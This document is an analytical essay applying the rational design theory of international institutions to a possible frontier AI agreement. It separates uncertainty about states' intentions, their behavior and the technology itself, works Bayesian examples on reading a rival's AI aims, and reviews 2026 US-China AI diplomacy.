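# Telling uncertainty about states' AI intentions apart from uncertainty about AI itself

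## Three things states may not know when they make an agreement

An international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would commit states to common rules on how they build, test or use those systems. The states negotiating it have to decide which others to admit. They might admit only governments they trust, because they believe a member with bad intentions will cheat or exploit the rest. If they think a dangerous AI system is equally a concern no matter who builds it, they might instead admit every state able to build one.

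Both approaches had backers in 2026. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times. In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) had announced a body whose ambitions, judging by the headline, were much wider. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected those calls in early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A few weeks earlier, Wagman (2026) had argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could do without trust if they agreed on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

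Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on what the negotiators do not know. Vetting other governments is sensible if the main unknown is what those governments want. But even a group of trustworthy states may be surprised if the main unknown is how the technology will behave.

### The theory of rational design

Rational design is a theory in international relations about why international institutions differ so much. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states shape institutions on purpose to solve the particular problems of cooperation they face. It defines an institution as any explicit arrangement, negotiated between international actors, that requires, forbids or permits some behavior. This definition includes treaties with no staff or headquarters but excludes tacit understandings.

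The claim was contentious. Realists, who explain world politics by power, tended to treat institutions as a cover for the wishes of strong states, while constructivists, who stress ideas and norms, tended to treat them as forces in their own right. Koremenos and colleagues answered the realists by pointing out that states fight hard over the design of institutions and that the results last a long time. The founders of the United Nations left Japan and Germany out of the Security Council in 1944–45, and by 2001 neither country had managed to reverse it. A membership rule for frontier AI could be as hard to undo.

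The theory covers five features of an institution:

- Membership: who belongs. The G-7 admits only rich countries, while the UN aims to include everyone.
- Scope: which issues the agreement covers. A 1965 deal between the United States and Canada dealt with trade in cars and little else.
- Centralization: whether one common body carries out shared tasks, such as collecting evidence. The International Monetary Fund gathers payments statistics so that its members need not.
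- Control: how members take decisions, including who has more votes and who has a veto.
- Flexibility: how the rules adapt to new circumstances, for instance through escape clauses or an expiry date that forces renegotiation.

Four kinds of problem drive the choice among these features: disagreement over how to share the gains from cooperation, temptation to cheat, a large number of states, and uncertainty. The predictions about uncertainty did best when other scholars tested the theory on eight cases from security, economics and the environment. *Rational Design*, the closing article of the same journal issue (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), counted fourteen tests of these predictions and thirteen confirmations. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because each contributor took up only the predictions relevant to the case at hand, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal concede that their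 own interest in uncertainty led them to make more predictions about it. The predictions also concern what states will do, not what will work, but the three think the same reasoning can support advice, which is what a government choosing members for an AI agreement needs.

### Choices, consequences and preferences

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to train a more powerful AI system. To understand their situation, an analyst has to know which option each state takes, what happens as a result, and how much each state likes that result. These choices, consequences and preferences are the elements of any strategic situation, and Koremenos and colleagues define one kind of uncertainty for each.

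Uncertainty about behavior is uncertainty about what another state is choosing to do, and in particular whether it is keeping an agreement. For example, governments that renounce biological weapons may be unable to tell whether the others have really stopped work on them.

States are uncertain about the state of the world when they do not know what the consequences of their own actions, other states' actions, or an institution's actions will be. The missing knowledge may be scientific and technical, or political and economic. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the Spratly Islands, off the southern coast of China, which several states claim. Nobody knows how much oil is there or what it will be worth, and any settlement has to take this into account.

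Uncertainty about preferences, or intentions, is uncertainty about what another state wants. When India tested nuclear weapons, for example, other states could not tell from the tests alone whether it meant to gain at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China.

Game theorists have their own terms for such gaps, which the paper avoids. A player has "imperfect information" if it cannot see some of the moves, and "incomplete information" if it does not know some of the payoffs, the numbers that record how well each player does. The second term is a problem because it covers two different gaps. The choices all the states make, *a*, and the state of the world, *w*, together produce a result, *f*(*a*, *w*). Each state attaches a value to that result, so its payoff is *u*(*f*(*a*, *w*)). An outsider needs to know both *w* and *u*, that state's preferences, to work out the payoff. A modeler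 can therefore treat a lack of either as incomplete information, and for many mathematical purposes this does no harm.

The distinction matters for the design of institutions. Koremenos and colleagues object that merging the kinds of uncertainty would hide how different rules help with different unknowns. They argue that membership rules may reduce uncertainty about preferences but not about the state of the world, while flexible rules help states live with an uncertain world without revealing who is cheating.

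Part of the reason is a difference in who holds the missing knowledge. The authors assume that every state knows its own preferences. If so, the answer to what a rival wants already exists in the rival's capital, and a well-made rule might draw it out. For the state of the world there may be nobody to ask. The claimants to the Spratlys could all be perfectly candid with one another and still not know how much oil is there. (The line is not perfectly sharp, since one claimant may have drilled a test well and kept quiet about it.)

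Uncertainty about behavior often makes it harder for states to cooperate, whereas uncertainty about the state of the world can sometimes make it easier. One plausible reason is that states have less cause to fight over a rule when they cannot tell who will gain from it.

Many disputes involve no uncertainty. When Canada and the United States divide the West Coast salmon catch, both know how many fish there are, and they disagree about shares. But Koremenos and colleagues found that many problems scholars had classified as enforcement problems were really problems of uncertainty. A state may fear that its partner is cheating because it cannot see what the partner is doing, or fear that its partner would like to cheat because it does not know the partner's preferences. An inspector might settle the first fear but not the second.

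Alexander Wendt, a constructivist who replied to the project in the same journal issue, objected that its definitions treat uncertainty as risk, meaning a set of known outcomes that each have a probability, as with a die. Sometimes nobody can list the outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Koremenos and colleagues accepted the criticism but said they preferred to start with problems they had the tools to solve. They added that states do not build extensive institutions to deal with problems they don't understand, because much of a negotiation consists of reaching a shared understanding of the problem. That defense is fair for oil reserves, where the range of possible answers is fairly clear, but weaker for frontier AI, which may have consequences that no negotiator has thought of.

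### When all three come at once: hormone-treated beef

Real disputes tend to mix the three kinds of uncertainty. The main example Koremenos and colleagues give is a trade dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, a common practice in the United States. The European Union banned imports of such meat from 1989. It was unclear whether Europe was protecting its consumers' health or its farmers' profits, which is uncertainty about preferences. It was also unclear whether the hormones were harmful, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. Koremenos and colleagues add that labels would have been an obvious solution, since shoppers could then have decided for themselves, but uncertainty about behavior stood in the way, because people doubted that anyone could monitor the labels.

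The World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef addressed whether Europe had justified the ban, which is a narrower question than whether the beef is safe. The paper treats the scientific question as closed, on the ground that a WTO panel ruled that the hormones posed no health threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), however, the 1997 panel ruled against Europe for not basing the ban on a risk assessment, among other breaches of trade rules. Europe appealed. The European Commission welcomed the result in 1998, pointing out that the appeal judges had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, although they kept the requirement for a risk assessment. The American government read the same judgment as a victory. According to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the US trade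 representative's summary of the case, the judges found that the ban bore no rational relation to the risk assessments Europe had carried out.

The science stayed in dispute. Europe commissioned more studies, and in 2003 it banned one hormone permanently and five others provisionally while it looked for better evidence. In 2008 the WTO issued a mixed ruling that let Europe keep the ban and the United States keep its retaliatory tariffs. The Congressional Research Service reported that as late as 2017 the United States still maintained that there was a worldwide scientific consensus that the meat was safe, while Europe still saw possible risks.

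This makes the example more instructive than the paper's version. As long as the two sides disputed the science, nobody could infer Europe's motive from the ban, because a cautious government and a protectionist one would both have kept it. European consumers had lived through a scandal over an illegal hormone in French veal and then through mad cow disease, which was unrelated to hormones but made people trust meat much less. European producers, meanwhile, feared cheaper imports at a time when the EU was storing costly surpluses of beef. Europe may have had both motives, in which case it had no single aim to identify.

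In the truce of 2009, Europe opened its market further to beef raised without the hormones, and the United States suspended some of its tariffs. The two sides needed to know only how farmers had raised the cattle, which a certificate could cover. This let them leave open the two hardest questions, about the motive and the science. The truce did not end the quarrel. Other exporting countries filled much of the new quota, and in December 2016 the United States took steps to bring the tariffs back. Still, the two sides had traded under the agreement for years.

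### When one unknown dominates

In other fields, the uncertainty is mostly of one kind. Koremenos and colleagues write that environmental affairs involve enormous uncertainty about the state of the world, most of it scientific, and much less about preferences. Governments have worried about how much damage emissions do and whether other countries would make the cuts they promised, but few have suspected a neighbor of wanting acid rain. Negotiators spent most of the first years of talks on global warming agreeing on what the problem was.

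The late Cold War was close to the reverse. Each superpower knew the other's forces well but could not be sure what the other wanted to do with them. The paper predicts that agreements in the two fields will differ accordingly. It draws this contrast in a few sentences and offers no measurements, so the two cases are best treated as reference points.

The superpowers could not tell whether they faced a security seeker or an expansionist. A security seeker is a state that arms, or races for a technology, only to be safe. An expansionist does so to gain at others' expense. The distinction matters because a state can reassure a security seeker by holding back, but the same restraint gives an expansionist an opening. Yet the two can look alike from outside, since a state may buy the same missile out of fear or greed.

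Asking a state about its intentions does not help much. An expansionist benefits from passing as a security seeker, because neighbors who believe it will lower their guard. A security seeker may have reason to exaggerate its readiness to fight, in the hope of deterring an attack. Since both types can benefit from claiming peaceful aims, a listener learns little from the claim. Koremenos and colleagues note that states may misrepresent their preferences through actions as well as words. For example, an expansionist can sign an agreement if doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

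Frontier AI has something in common with both the Cold War and the environment, so it does not obviously belong with either. A government may race to build it out of fear or ambition, as with missiles, and its rivals cannot easily tell which. The systems may also do things their makers did not foresee, which is closer to what the early climate negotiators faced. The largest of the three uncertainties need not be the one that matters most to the choice of rules. A group of states might know very little about whether its rival is a security seeker or an expansionist, but if it would want the same inspections either way, finding out would not change the inspection rules.

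## Sorting the open questions about frontier AI

To say which uncertainty matters most, we first need a way to tell which kind an open question involves. Koremenos and colleagues, who wrote long before frontier AI existed, offer definitions and examples but no procedure for sorting questions. Their definitions do suggest sorting each question by what would answer it.

Suppose a government could watch everything a rival does and read a complete record of the rival government's private deliberations, in which officials say frankly what they want. If watching the rival would settle a question, the uncertainty is about behavior. If only the record would settle it, the uncertainty is about preferences. If neither would, the uncertainty is about the state of the world.

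The camera comes first because the record would also reveal a good deal about behavior, such as the approval of a budget for a secret project. The source also has to settle the question, not just bear on it. For example, the record might contain the rival's best estimate of how dangerous AI is. Other governments would want to read that estimate, but it could be wrong.

This section uses the test to sort eight questions that negotiators might face. Koremenos and colleagues never discussed these questions, so the sorting extends their theory, and readers could reasonably dispute one or two placements. Alignment methods are the techniques developers use to make an AI system pursue the goals they intend.

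| Open question | What would answer it | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Would the rival exploit a lead in AI to coerce its neighbors? | Its private deliberations | Preferences |
| How much risk of catastrophe would it accept in order to come first? | Its private deliberations | Preferences |
| Does it want a treaty to slow AI down, or only to slow its competitors? | Its private deliberations | Preferences |
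| Is it running a secret training project? | Watching what it does | Behavior |
| Has it stolen another country's AI models? | Watching what it does | Behavior |
| Does it carry out the safety tests it promised? | Watching what it does | Behavior |
| Will alignment methods hold for stronger systems? | Neither | State of the world |
| Would a lead of a few months bring a lasting military advantage? | Neither | State of the world |

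It is more useful to compare the groups by who could answer their questions than by how many questions each contains, since anyone can split one question into five. A defector from the rival's cabinet could answer the questions about preferences, and an inspector with enough access could answer those about behavior. Nobody can yet answer the last two. On military advantage, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. Spying on the rival would not settle this question, because the rival's experts presumably disagree about it too.

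### Questions that do not sort cleanly

The rival's level of capability belongs partly to each of two groups, because what the rival has built is a question about its behavior, while what such a system can do is a question about the state of the world. The camera would show how many chips the rival has and how long it trained a system on them, but not everything the system can do, because the developers themselves may still be finding out. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments might look at the same systems and each conclude that it is ahead, and in a crisis both might go to war expecting to win.

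Some of the ignorance about capability is deliberate. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* analyzes models in which two states start with no secrets from each other, invest in military capacity and then bargain in a crisis. Each state has reason to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Inspectors could in principle remove this ignorance, but it is less clear that they should. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to study when states would agree to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. They conjecture that a pause is easier to sustain when each side is unsure how far ahead or behind it is. They have not modeled this themselves, but rely on an earlier model in which knowing too much about a rival's progress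 led developers to neglect safety.

Intentions that a government has not yet formed are harder to place. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states know their own preferences, but a government that has never had a decisive lead in AI may not have decided what it would do with one. The record of its deliberations would then contain an unresolved debate or nothing on the subject. Since neither source would settle the question, the test classes it as uncertainty about the state of the world. The answer depends on events still to come, such as who is in office when the lead arrives. Entry requirements cannot screen for such an aim, because the government does not have it yet.

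*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this worry. It draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which participants play governments and AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. The facilitators found that American elections tended to disrupt the country's long-term strategy, so a rival that had correctly read one administration's intentions could be wrong about the next.

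Scholars would disagree about how to treat such a case, partly because they mean different things by uncertainty. In *Uncertain about Uncertainty* (2007), Brian Rathbun found four meanings in the study of international relations. Realists mean fear, because they think a state can never be sure of others' intentions and so prepares for the worst. Rationalists, among them Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, mean ignorance that more information would resolve. Cognitivists, who study how leaders think, mean confusion, since leaders may have plenty of information and still not know how to interpret it. Constructivists mean indeterminacy, because in their view events have no fixed meaning until shared norms and identities give them one.

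The sorting test presupposes the rationalist meaning of uncertainty. A realist would object that a state's record today does not bind its future government. This is a fair point about AI, because a new capability could change what a state can aim for. A cognitivist would expect analysts to misread the record. That worry applies just as much to technical evidence, since two competent teams can draw different conclusions from the same test of an AI system. On the constructivist view, a government may work out what it wants from AI only by dealing with other governments. The sorting test still helps to show what kind of information is missing, but that information may not exist, and people may not understand it if it does.

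Private developers raise the question of whose preferences count, since the rival government's record would not contain a company's plans. One could extend the test to companies by imagining access to their board minutes and laboratories, but negotiators would then have many more actors' preferences to consider. One could instead consider only governments and ask whether each can make its companies comply. This is a question about ability, because a government with excellent intentions may still fail. Koremenos and colleagues cite an argument by George Downs and David Rocke for keeping such a state out of a treaty, because the other members have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it each time it breaks the agreement.

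Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in the *Intelligence Rising* games tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, either by nationalizing them or by partnering with them. Deception was common even when there was an agreement to slow progress. These findings rest on three facilitators' recollections of games in which people played the companies, so they are better evidence of how informed participants expect companies to act than of how real companies act.

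A rival's beliefs about AI risk are the hardest case to sort. The test puts them under preferences because the record would reveal them. But a belief that AI is safe is an opinion about the state of the world rather than a preference, and it may be mistaken. In the notation of the theory, a state's payoff is *u*(*f*(*a*, *w*)), where *w* is the state of the world. No government can see *w*, so each chooses according to its own estimate of it. An outsider who knew the rival's preferences perfectly, and knew the truth about AI as well, could still fail to predict the rival's choice without knowing what the rival believes.

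Such beliefs can change the strategic situation even if the states' goals stay the same. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that this is wrong if superintelligence has a non-negligible chance of starting a war, escaping control or disrupting a state's own political system. Both sides would then prefer that neither build it. The race becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if the other did but race if the other raced. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A government that does not see those dangers will still think it is in a prisoner's dilemma,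 and will race.

### Strategic and analytic uncertainty

Eight years before the theory of rational design appeared, Keisuke Iida's *Analytic Uncertainty and International Cooperation* (1993) distinguished strategic uncertainty from analytic uncertainty. A government faces strategic uncertainty when it does not know enough about the other players, such as what they want. It faces analytic uncertainty when it does not know how the world works, so it cannot tell what its actions will lead to even if it knows the other players well.

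Analytic uncertainty is close to uncertainty about the state of the world. Iida's terms are coarser than the three kinds of uncertainty in rational design, but they make it easier to describe an awkward case, a rival's belief about AI risk. That belief is the rival's answer to an analytic question, and everyone else's uncertainty about it is strategic.

Iida applied the distinction to economic policy, where governments disagreed about what a tax cut or a looser monetary policy would do at home and abroad. Economists had already studied how much such disagreements mattered. In *The Sources of Disagreement Among International Macro Models*, Frankel supposed that two authorities each believed in an economic model, and that the true model might be a different one. Bargaining raised welfare in only 819 of the 1,210 combinations of these models. Frankel concluded that disagreement about the true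 model may be a more serious obstacle to successful coordination than the lack of institutions to enforce a deal.

*International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree* (Frankel and Rockett, 1988) showed that two governments with different models of the economy can find a package that each expects to benefit from, but that the package may move their economies in the wrong direction. The same could happen with AI. Suppose one government fears that large training runs might produce an uncontrollable system, and another dislikes them because they waste electricity. Both would sign a limit on training runs, and inspectors might confirm that both kept to it. If the danger came instead from the way companies used smaller systems, the agreement would do little good, even though both governments had acted in good faith.

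Uncertainty may even make agreement easier. *Policy Coordination under Model Disagreement and Uncertainty* (Hefeker and Neugart, 2019) found that the more countries disagree about how policies work, the more uncertain they must be about how those policies affect one another before they will cooperate. This fits the claim by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal that uncertainty about the state of the world sometimes helps. But it is a weak basis for optimism about AI, because the paper compared well-developed models of economies studied for decades, and negotiators on frontier AI have nothing comparable.

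### Why conduct cannot separate beliefs from preferences

It is hard for governments to work out a rival's beliefs and preferences from what it does. Suppose, for example, that a government continues a dangerous AI project if its gain of 20 exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the weight it gives to catastrophe.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Weight | Expected loss | Decision |
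|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A, own estimate | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Presses on |
| Government B, own estimate | 10% | 100 | 10 | Presses on |
| Government A, shared evidence | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Stops |
| Government B, shared evidence | 10% | 100 | 10 | Presses on |

At first, governments A and B both press ahead with frontier AI, but for different reasons. A would hate a catastrophe but thinks one is very unlikely, while B thinks it is ten times as likely but minds it a tenth as much. While these views hold, observing their behavior cannot distinguish them, because each government's choice depends only on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is multiplied by how much it minds one, and that product is the same for both. Once shared evidence persuades both that the chance is 10%, A stops and B continues, which shows that B gives less weight to catastrophe than A does.

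A stops once the chance exceeds 2%, and B once it exceeds 20%, so the evidence helps an observer tell them apart only if it puts the chance between those figures. At 1% both would continue, and at 30% both would stop, so the observer would learn nothing about the difference between them. This would matter less at 30%, since neither would be running the project.

Economists face the same problem when they study individual choice. They often offer people bets to find out what they believe. But if a government declined a bet that would pay it a billion dollars in the event of an AI catastrophe, it might think catastrophe unlikely, or it might expect the money to be useless afterward. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes the long-standing problem that ordinary choices cannot identify a person's beliefs unless one assumes that the person values a given outcome equally however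 the uncertain event turns out. That assumption is plainly false for a catastrophe.

There are ways around this in theory. Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the original event is settled, and using the answer to infer the belief. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an observer can recover both beliefs and values by comparing how often people choose each option when they have less information and when they have more. The example above works the same way, with the shared evidence as the extra information. Lu suggests applying the method to job hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where an observer can watch many decisions, but a government may decide only once whether to build a superintelligent system.

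How much weight a state gives to AI catastrophe depends partly on how bad it thinks defeat by a rival would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* uses a model in which a state is as unhappy to be overpowered by a rival as to suffer nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper calls this unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting when the estimated chance of AI catastrophe is low. Two governments that agree on every technical question will therefore take different risks if only one of them fears defeat nearly as much as extinction.

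A state's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Each state rates the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, a state that rates the harm below about 0.76 will race even if its rival pauses. A state that rates it above about 2.16 will pause even if its rival races. Between those figures, a state does whatever it expects its rival to do. Two states that would both prefer a pause may therefore end up racing, and from outside they would look the same as two states that did not care about catastrophe.

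Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as a fact common to both sides and leave differences in belief to later work. They then argue that states see the cost as rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits since 2023. People may sign a letter because they have come to think catastrophe more likely or because they have thought harder about how bad it would be, and the evidence does not show which. New technical findings might change the first judgment without changing the second.

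### How facts about AI can reveal intentions

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an idea of how much a government could learn from seeing a rival race. Suppose it begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that the rival is an expansionist, and that expansionists race with probability 0.95. Security seekers race less often, but still with probability 0.8, because many of them think the technology is safe enough and are afraid of coming second. The chance that a state seen racing is an expansionist is then

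0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54.

The government has learned almost nothing, since nearly every state races. Now suppose that all sides accept strong evidence that the technology is dangerous, and that this cuts the probability of a security seeker racing to 0.2. The same calculation then gives 0.83. The rival has not changed its behavior, but its racing is much more suspicious because a state that only wanted to be safe would probably have stopped.

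Restraint also becomes more reassuring. Seeing a rival hold back would cut the estimate from 50% to 20% before the evidence, and to 6% afterward. The frequency of restraint changes even more, from one state in eight before the evidence to more than two in five afterward.

In the dispute over hormone-treated beef, the unsettled science made Europe's motive hard to see in the same way. If something similar is true of AI, even a negotiator who cares only about states' intentions has a reason to want the technical questions settled.

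However, much depends on the assumption that expansionists keep racing. Roussel and colleagues point out that an AI system outside human control threatens its developer as well as its rivals, so an ambitious government might also become afraid to race. If the evidence cut the expansionists' probability of racing to 0.5, seeing a state race would raise the estimated probability that it is expansionist from 50% to 71%. If the evidence cut their probability of racing to 0.2, the same as for security seekers, the estimate would stay at 50%. Security seekers also have to trust one another enough to stop. Those in a trust dilemma may fully accept the evidence and still race because they expect others to.

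Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, reached a related condition in a different way. Trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both conditions depend on the types behaving differently. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model of mistrust in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This suggests that people can follow the reasoning, though players in a laboratory have far less to lose than governments do.

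### Misstating technical beliefs

This requires governments to accept the evidence openly, and some will have reason not to. Suppose government B puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and presses on. If it admits this, others can see how little weight it gives to catastrophe. B therefore has a reason to claim that its own scientists put the chance at 1%. Government A pressed on at 1% even though it dreads catastrophe, so B could pass for a well-meaning skeptic too.

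The possibility of such a pretense weakens the inference even if no state uses it. Suppose outsiders think that half of all security seekers sincerely reject the evidence and race with probability 0.8, while the rest accept it and race with probability 0.2. Security seekers then race with an average probability of 0.5. Seeing a state race raises the estimated probability that it is expansionist to 66%, instead of the 83% it would reach if all security seekers accepted the evidence. An expansionist benefits from this doubt as long as others believe that an honest government might think AI is safe, even if they don't think so themselves.

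Governments may also exaggerate the danger. A state that has fallen behind might do so hoping the leader will slow down, and a leader might do so to justify rules that keep others from catching up. Research on other kinds of bargaining gives some reason to expect this. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* finds that when the effects of a policy change are uncertain, states that are not vulnerable to it gain by claiming they are, because they can then avoid paying compensation or even receive some. A country with a small AI industry might likewise overstate how much a pause would hurt it.

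The same incentives can hinder an obvious remedy, which is to hand the technical questions to a common body. In the formal model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states misrepresent their preferences to move joint policy closer to what they want. They delegate to an international organization only if their interests are fairly well aligned and they have little uncertainty about one another's preferences. If this also holds for AI, states that badly need a neutral judge of the evidence may be unwilling to appoint one.

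A false technical belief is easier for other governments to challenge than a false statement of intent, because they can repeat experiments but have no direct way to check a cabinet's private thoughts. They can also look at how a skeptical government treats AI at home. If it calls the danger negligible but spends heavily to contain its own systems, it is probably more worried than it admits, although a government that thought catastrophe unlikely but was strongly averse to it would also spend the money. Experiments can only test existing systems, while the beliefs that matter most concern stronger systems that nobody has built. A government can give the same answer about those systems whether or not its skepticism is sincere.

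## How much states know about one another's AI intentions

A negotiator does not need to know everything a rival wants, only the intentions that would change the terms of an agreement. For frontier AI, four stand out:

- Whether the rival would keep a limit on AI development that others could verify. If it would not, the agreement needs heavy penalties, or may not be worth signing.
- Whether it would use a decisive lead to coerce others. If it would, the members have to stop any one state from getting far ahead, even by legal means.
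- Whether it is aiming for superintelligence or mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. A cap on the largest training runs would cost the first kind of government much more than the second.
- Whether it wants safety rules because it fears the technology or because they would hold a competitor back. This affects which rules it will propose and whether it will accept them for itself.

### Weighing evidence by what it would cost to fake

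Governments have reasons to misstate their intentions, so evidence of an intention is more useful when a government with the opposite intention would be less likely to produce it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival would keep a verified limit. Nearly every government praises AI safety in speeches, say 95% of those that would keep the limit and 90% of those that would break it. Such a speech raises the estimate only to 51%. Now suppose that half of the governments that would keep the limit, but only a tenth of those that would break it, would offer to open their data centers to foreign inspectors before signing anything. Such an offer would raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

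By this standard, speeches are the weakest evidence. Published plans are a little better, because a false plan would mislead the government's own officials, who act on it, as well as foreigners. Budgets and laws are better still, because budgets use up money and laws restrict people at home. Concessions are usually the best evidence, because the government gives up something it values.

But an expensive action shows a government's intentions only if it would cost more for a government that was pretending to have them. A frightened government would pay for data centers as readily as an ambitious one, so paying for them doesn't show which it is.

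### The United States

The American government has been blunt about wanting to win in AI. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins." He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, but also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

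Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and one of the officials in charge of AI policy, went further in a June speech, saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). According to a Chinese account of the speech, 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), he ranked this risk above worries about safety or lost jobs. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

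These speeches are only words, but a government trying to reassure Beijing would not choose them, so they are more believable as evidence that Washington wants to lead. They may still exaggerate how much Washington fears losing. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) notes that Trump has aimed similar warnings largely at Americans who want to restrict data centers or slow AI down, and citing a foreign threat is a useful way to argue against them. The speeches also don't show whether the United States is a security seeker or an expansionist, since either could fear coming second.

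Controls on chip exports are better evidence, because they cost American companies sales. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules extend to chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the curbs could strain a fragile détente. The administration was evidently willing to accept lost sales and goodwill to keep its lead.

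The United States has given up much less to reduce the dangers it says it shares with China. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that relies on AI. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. That account mentions no agreement about military decisions. Even if the two leaders did agree, they gave up little, because few leaders want to hand a war over to a machine and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a human had approved a strike.

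On the day of that meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also said his government would oppose "any form of robust regulation," according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he and Xi had agreed to set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that even then Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

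### China

Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. At the White House in September, Xi said the United States and China had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Premier Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organization in July 2025, and a year later China and 28 other countries founded it, with headquarters in Shanghai.

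Other governments can learn only a limited amount about China's intentions from this. Both a government that feared uncontrolled AI and one that wanted influence over developing countries would found such a body, and hosting it requires no sacrifice. The sums are also small. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi promised $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation, covering clean energy, small businesses and digital technology. By comparison, the city government of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan, roughly $28 million, into a single robot maker, according to Harvard's D3, a business research institute.

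China gives up more with its domestic rules, since they bind its own companies. By early 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services. But the agency also polices online speech, so the rules are weak evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of the technology. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, set out the party's concerns in an essay in September 2026. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that he accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumors with AI and warned that "certain countries" could mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. He promised more international cooperation, especially with poorer countries, but did not mention talks with the United States.

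China has often asked Washington to relax its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. A government that thought catastrophe was close might not bargain this way. But a government might also do so because it thought the talks were a trap, and Chinese officials worry that AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead.

The two countries explain China's behavior in opposite ways. In his June speech, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that America therefore had to stay ahead. *Deep mutual distrust* gives nearly the opposite account, that China has long resisted bilateral talks in fields where it thinks it is behind. An adviser to the Chinese government says China may now stop linking AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories have released several impressive models since April. A wider American lead would make China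 more willing to negotiate if Bessent is right, but less willing if the adviser is right. China has agreed to talk, which is consistent with both accounts.

### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

American analysts disagree about what China's leaders want from AI. The disagreement is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks. Many developers see AGI as the step before superintelligence.

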